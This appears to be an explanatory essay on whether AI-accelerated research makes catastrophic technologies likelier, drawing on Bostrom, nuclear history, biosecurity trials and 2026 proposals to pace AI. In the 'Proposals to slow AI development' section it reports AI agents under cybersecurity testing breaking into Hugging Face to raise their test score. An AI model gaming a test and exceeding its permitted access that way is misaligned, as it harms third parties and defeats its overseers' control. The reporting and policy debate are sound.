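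Bostrom imagines a history in which Szilard discovered that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. To persuade other physicists to keep quiet, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but the expelled students would have wondered what the danger was, and some would have worked it out. Nobody could have collected all the glass and metal in the world. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but Szilard could not have known that in 1933.

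Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a fall in world output of more than half, lasting over a decade. He describes three features that make today's world vulnerable: states can't reliably stop individuals from doing something illegal, no dependable mechanism makes countries cooperate on global problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

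Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His remedy for the worst cases is constant surveillance of everyone in the world, which could itself be disastrous if the wrong government ran it.

The urn analogy alone is not a reason to prefer slower research. Drawing faster brings a black ball sooner, but a slower civilisation would eventually draw the same ball. Speed matters only if it changes how well prepared people are when that happens. People can also influence the order in which they draw the balls. IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) argues in its foreword to *The Launch Sequence* that the order in which people develop technologies may matter as much as which ones they develop. For example, a new virus would be much less dangerous if people could already make a vaccine in weeks.

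### How often does research produce something like the bomb?

The atomic bomb is only one case, so to judge how often such weapons appear, we can look at other inventions from the same period. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the main inventions of 1925 to 2025. The military ones include assault rifles, jet aircraft, radar, spy satellites, drones, and chemical, biological and atomic weapons.

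Only nuclear and biological weapons look capable of killing on the scale that Bostrom describes. There were about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak of the Cold War. An engineered disease might kill as many people as a nuclear war, but nobody has tested this. Chemical weapons are harder to use on that scale because an attacker has to deliver them to every victim, while a disease spreads by itself. So the century produced one or two technologies of this kind among hundreds of important inventions.

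One or two cases are too few to estimate reliably how often such technologies appear. If they appear at random and we count one in a century, the 95% confidence interval for the average rate runs from one every 4,000 years to one every 18 years. The chance of finding at least one in the next century's worth of research would then be anywhere from about 2.5% to almost 100%.

The count could also overstate or understate the danger. People talk about this century partly because it contained the bomb, and the century before it had nothing comparable, which suggests a lower rate. But if a technology had destroyed the world, nobody would be around to count it, so a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

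Physics gives some reason to doubt that weapons will make another jump like the one from chemical to nuclear energy. Antimatter would release about a thousand times more energy per kilogram than fission, but nobody can mine it, and making it takes far more energy than it releases. Biology is more worrying, because a living thing that copies itself can have a large effect without a large factory.

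### What might a faster century contain?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think rapid progress would raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years. They discuss four kinds of destructive technology:

- **Engineered diseases.** The Black Death killed between a third and half of Europe's population, and they think a designed disease could be worse.
- **Drone swarms.** One insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar, and attacking with drones is currently much cheaper than defending against them.
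- **Larger nuclear arsenals.** Nuclear weapons multiplied the power of the world's explosives about ten-thousandfold by the 1980s. A much larger industrial economy could multiply it again.
- **Atomically precise manufacturing.** Machines that assembled objects from individual molecules could make medicines, but also most of the other weapons on this list.

Only some of these dangers depend on new ideas. Countries already know how to build nuclear warheads, and to build more they would need factories. Small drones mostly need better engineering and cheap production. Engineered diseases and atomically precise manufacturing depend much more on research, so they fit the argument from Szilard better. But nobody has shown that general-purpose machines for atomically precise manufacturing are possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that living cells already assemble proteins from smaller molecules,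 which is good evidence that some such machines can exist, but not that one could make almost anything.

A discovery can also be dangerous without being a weapon. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on underwater detection ten times faster. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, and their value as a deterrent depends on how hard they are to find. In this scenario, before the last submarine first went to sea, detection science would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life. Pruet and colleagues write that no government has the experience to handle "a century of military science occurring every decade".

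This is an illustration, with no prediction of whether or when it will happen. It also leaves out some of the work, since a navy that learned how to find submarines would still have to build the sensors and place them across an ocean. But even a rumour that one side could soon find the other's submarines might make a crisis more dangerous.

### How long did it take to control nuclear weapons?

Physicists and engineers built a working bomb less than seven years after the discovery of fission, but diplomats took much longer to agree on any limits.

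| Event | Date | Years after the discovery of fission | Years after the first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb test | July 1945 | 6.6 | 0 |
| United States presents the Baruch Plan | June 1946 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Partial test-ban treaty signed | August 1963 | 24.6 | 18.1 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature | July 1968 | 29.5 | 23.0 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty takes effect | March 1970 | 31.2 | 24.6 |

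The Baruch Plan would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first, and the plan failed. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. By the time of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries had tested a bomb. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and those that had them promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

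Suppose that after July 1945 technology had developed ten times as fast while diplomacy had kept its old pace. The first hydrogen bomb test would have followed the first atomic test by about nine months instead of more than seven years, which would have put it before Baruch presented his plan. The Soviet Union would have flown an intercontinental missile before the end of 1946. The 18 years between the first atomic test and the test-ban treaty would have brought as much technological change as 180 years at the actual pace.

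MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that faster change would leave less time to make decisions in a crisis. Robert Kennedy, who helped negotiate during the Cuban Missile Crisis, later wrote that the government would have chosen a different and much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours. If events had moved ten times faster, President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

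But the slow pace of nuclear diplomacy doesn't show that more time would have helped. Lack of time wasn't why the Baruch Plan failed. Stalin wanted a bomb, and would probably have wanted one just as much if physicists had taken twenty years to build the first. The test-ban treaty came only ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, which had frightened both governments. If fear leads to agreement more reliably than time does, faster technology might also bring agreements sooner. That would be a dangerous way to reach them, because a crisis bad enough to frighten governments could also become a war.

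### Would industry, defences or slow adoption limit the danger?

The need for materials and factories has limited the spread of nuclear weapons for eighty years. Only nine states have the weapons, and IFP notes that they have spread more slowly than most experts expected. In 1941 Britain knew how to make a bomb but couldn't afford the plants. A country with a million AI physicists would still need uranium to build a bomb.

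This protection is much weaker against weapons that are small, can copy themselves or consist of software. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect that robots could eventually build factories that make more robots, which would weaken the protection against every other weapon. They think this would start slowly, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. The slow start would probably give other countries some time to notice.

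Faster research could also speed up defences. AI can find software weaknesses for attackers to exploit or for owners to repair. IFP thinks faster defensive work may be enough in cybersecurity, because defenders can quickly adopt the same tools. For diseases, it recommends better vaccine technology, ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in indoor air, and monitoring sewage for new infections. The first fully approved mRNA vaccine against Covid-19 took nine months to develop, more than ten times faster than usual.

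Faster defensive research might reduce the total danger. Suppose, for illustration, that existing nuclear arsenals carry a 0.5% risk of a catastrophic war each year until somebody invents a way to remove that risk. If the invention takes 100 years, the chance of a war before then is 39%. If AI helps shorten that to ten years, the chance is 5%.

Relying on defences has two problems. First, a purely defensive invention could start a war. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of missile defence. The first country with a reliable system could attack without fearing retaliation, so its rivals might attack before it was finished. Second, defences tend to need more time outside the laboratory than attacks do. A vaccine needs safety trials and distribution to billions of people, while an attacker needs neither. For this reason, IFP thinks parts of biology favour the attacker, and it wants to restrict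 some dangerous tools there as well as build defences.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people adopt powerful technologies slowly. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work. On this view, even a sudden increase in what AI can do would change the world more gradually, and society would have time to adapt. They prefer strengthening defences to restricting who can have AI. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks armed forces are also slow to adopt new technology, and compared the military's position to sitting in front of a feast with "your jaw wired shut".

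The history of the bomb is a reason not to rely on slow adoption. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after the first test, because the Army had spent years preparing to use it. A whole economy may need decades to adopt a technology, but a small group of attackers can start using it without waiting for anyone else. Slow adoption could even increase the danger, because hospitals and power companies would still be running old software when attackers had the newest tools. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that most of the economy adopts new technology slowly, but the danger comes mainly from those who adopt it quickly.

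### What does current evidence show?

Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in February 2026 that tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little experience attempted a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the main sequence of tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

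The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. A very large effect is therefore unlikely for those models and people, but a moderate one remains possible. The trial also provides little evidence about experts or about models from late 2026, which are far more capable. The low completion rate in both groups fits the view that laboratory work depends heavily on practical skill, which written advice can't fully replace.

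Developers' own assessments are more worrying, though less rigorous. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5, with its safeguards removed, could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources, but judged that it had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In September OpenAI placed Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework, and limited access to the model's full abilities. The companies might play down a danger to avoid regulation or exaggerate it to make a model sound impressive.

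This evidence suggests that AI has increased the danger sooner in computer security than in biology. We would expect this from the argument about bottlenecks, since an attack on a computer needs no laboratory.

### Proposals to slow AI development

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to get a higher score on the test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said the industry might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new AI abilities.

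*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 28 July that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories wanted the option to slow down, because each company and country is under pressure not to do so alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed it, went further and compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction that people can survive only by agreeing to slow it.

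In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei had called for compulsory testing of advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should also improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what uncontrolled agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

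His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with almost the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to learn how to make AI reliably do what people intend. He says a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

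This differs from the nuclear argument because the danger comes from the AI itself rather than from something it helps people invent. Agents can break into computers without discovering a new force of nature. But slowing AI development would also delay the speedup of other research, so the same policy addresses both dangers.

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more specific proposal. All developers would promise not to cross certain limits until researchers could understand and monitor AI better. One limit might use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he did not say what the first limit should be.

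On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and safety standards that companies must meet before going further. Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will try a 14-day wait. Also on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required at each stage.

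Many critics think these plans are much too weak. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier," Part 2* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, not one or two. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Two other researchers at Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, warn that approving models one at a time could give companies official backing for dangerous work, because nobody can yet reliably tell which models are safe.

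Others doubt that Anthropic means it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with much of the November essay, points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei says he will now make a law giving the government that power one of his top priorities, so Bullock's criticism should be easy to test when Congress considers one.

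Opponents of slowing down mostly worry about losing a race or losing the benefits. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. Amodei also opposes a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

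IFP, which wants to speed up defensive and medical research in particular, says that proposals to reduce AI risk often neglect the harm caused by delay. It cites a list of achievable medical technologies, including better vaccines against malaria and tuberculosis, that together would save about 3.6 million lives a year. A slowdown that delayed all of them by a year would mean about that many more deaths. But most still need trials and factories, so a year's delay in AI might delay them by much less.

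A voluntary slowdown also has the weakness of Szilard's secrecy campaign in 1939, which failed when one laboratory in Paris refused to join. Evaluators inside companies could at least show each company whether its rivals were keeping their promises, which the physicists of 1939 had no way to check, but they couldn't do this for a country that didn't let them in. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less advanced models to copy and fewer new methods to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese companies now rely on American work, and they would probably rely on it less the longer the slowdown lasted.
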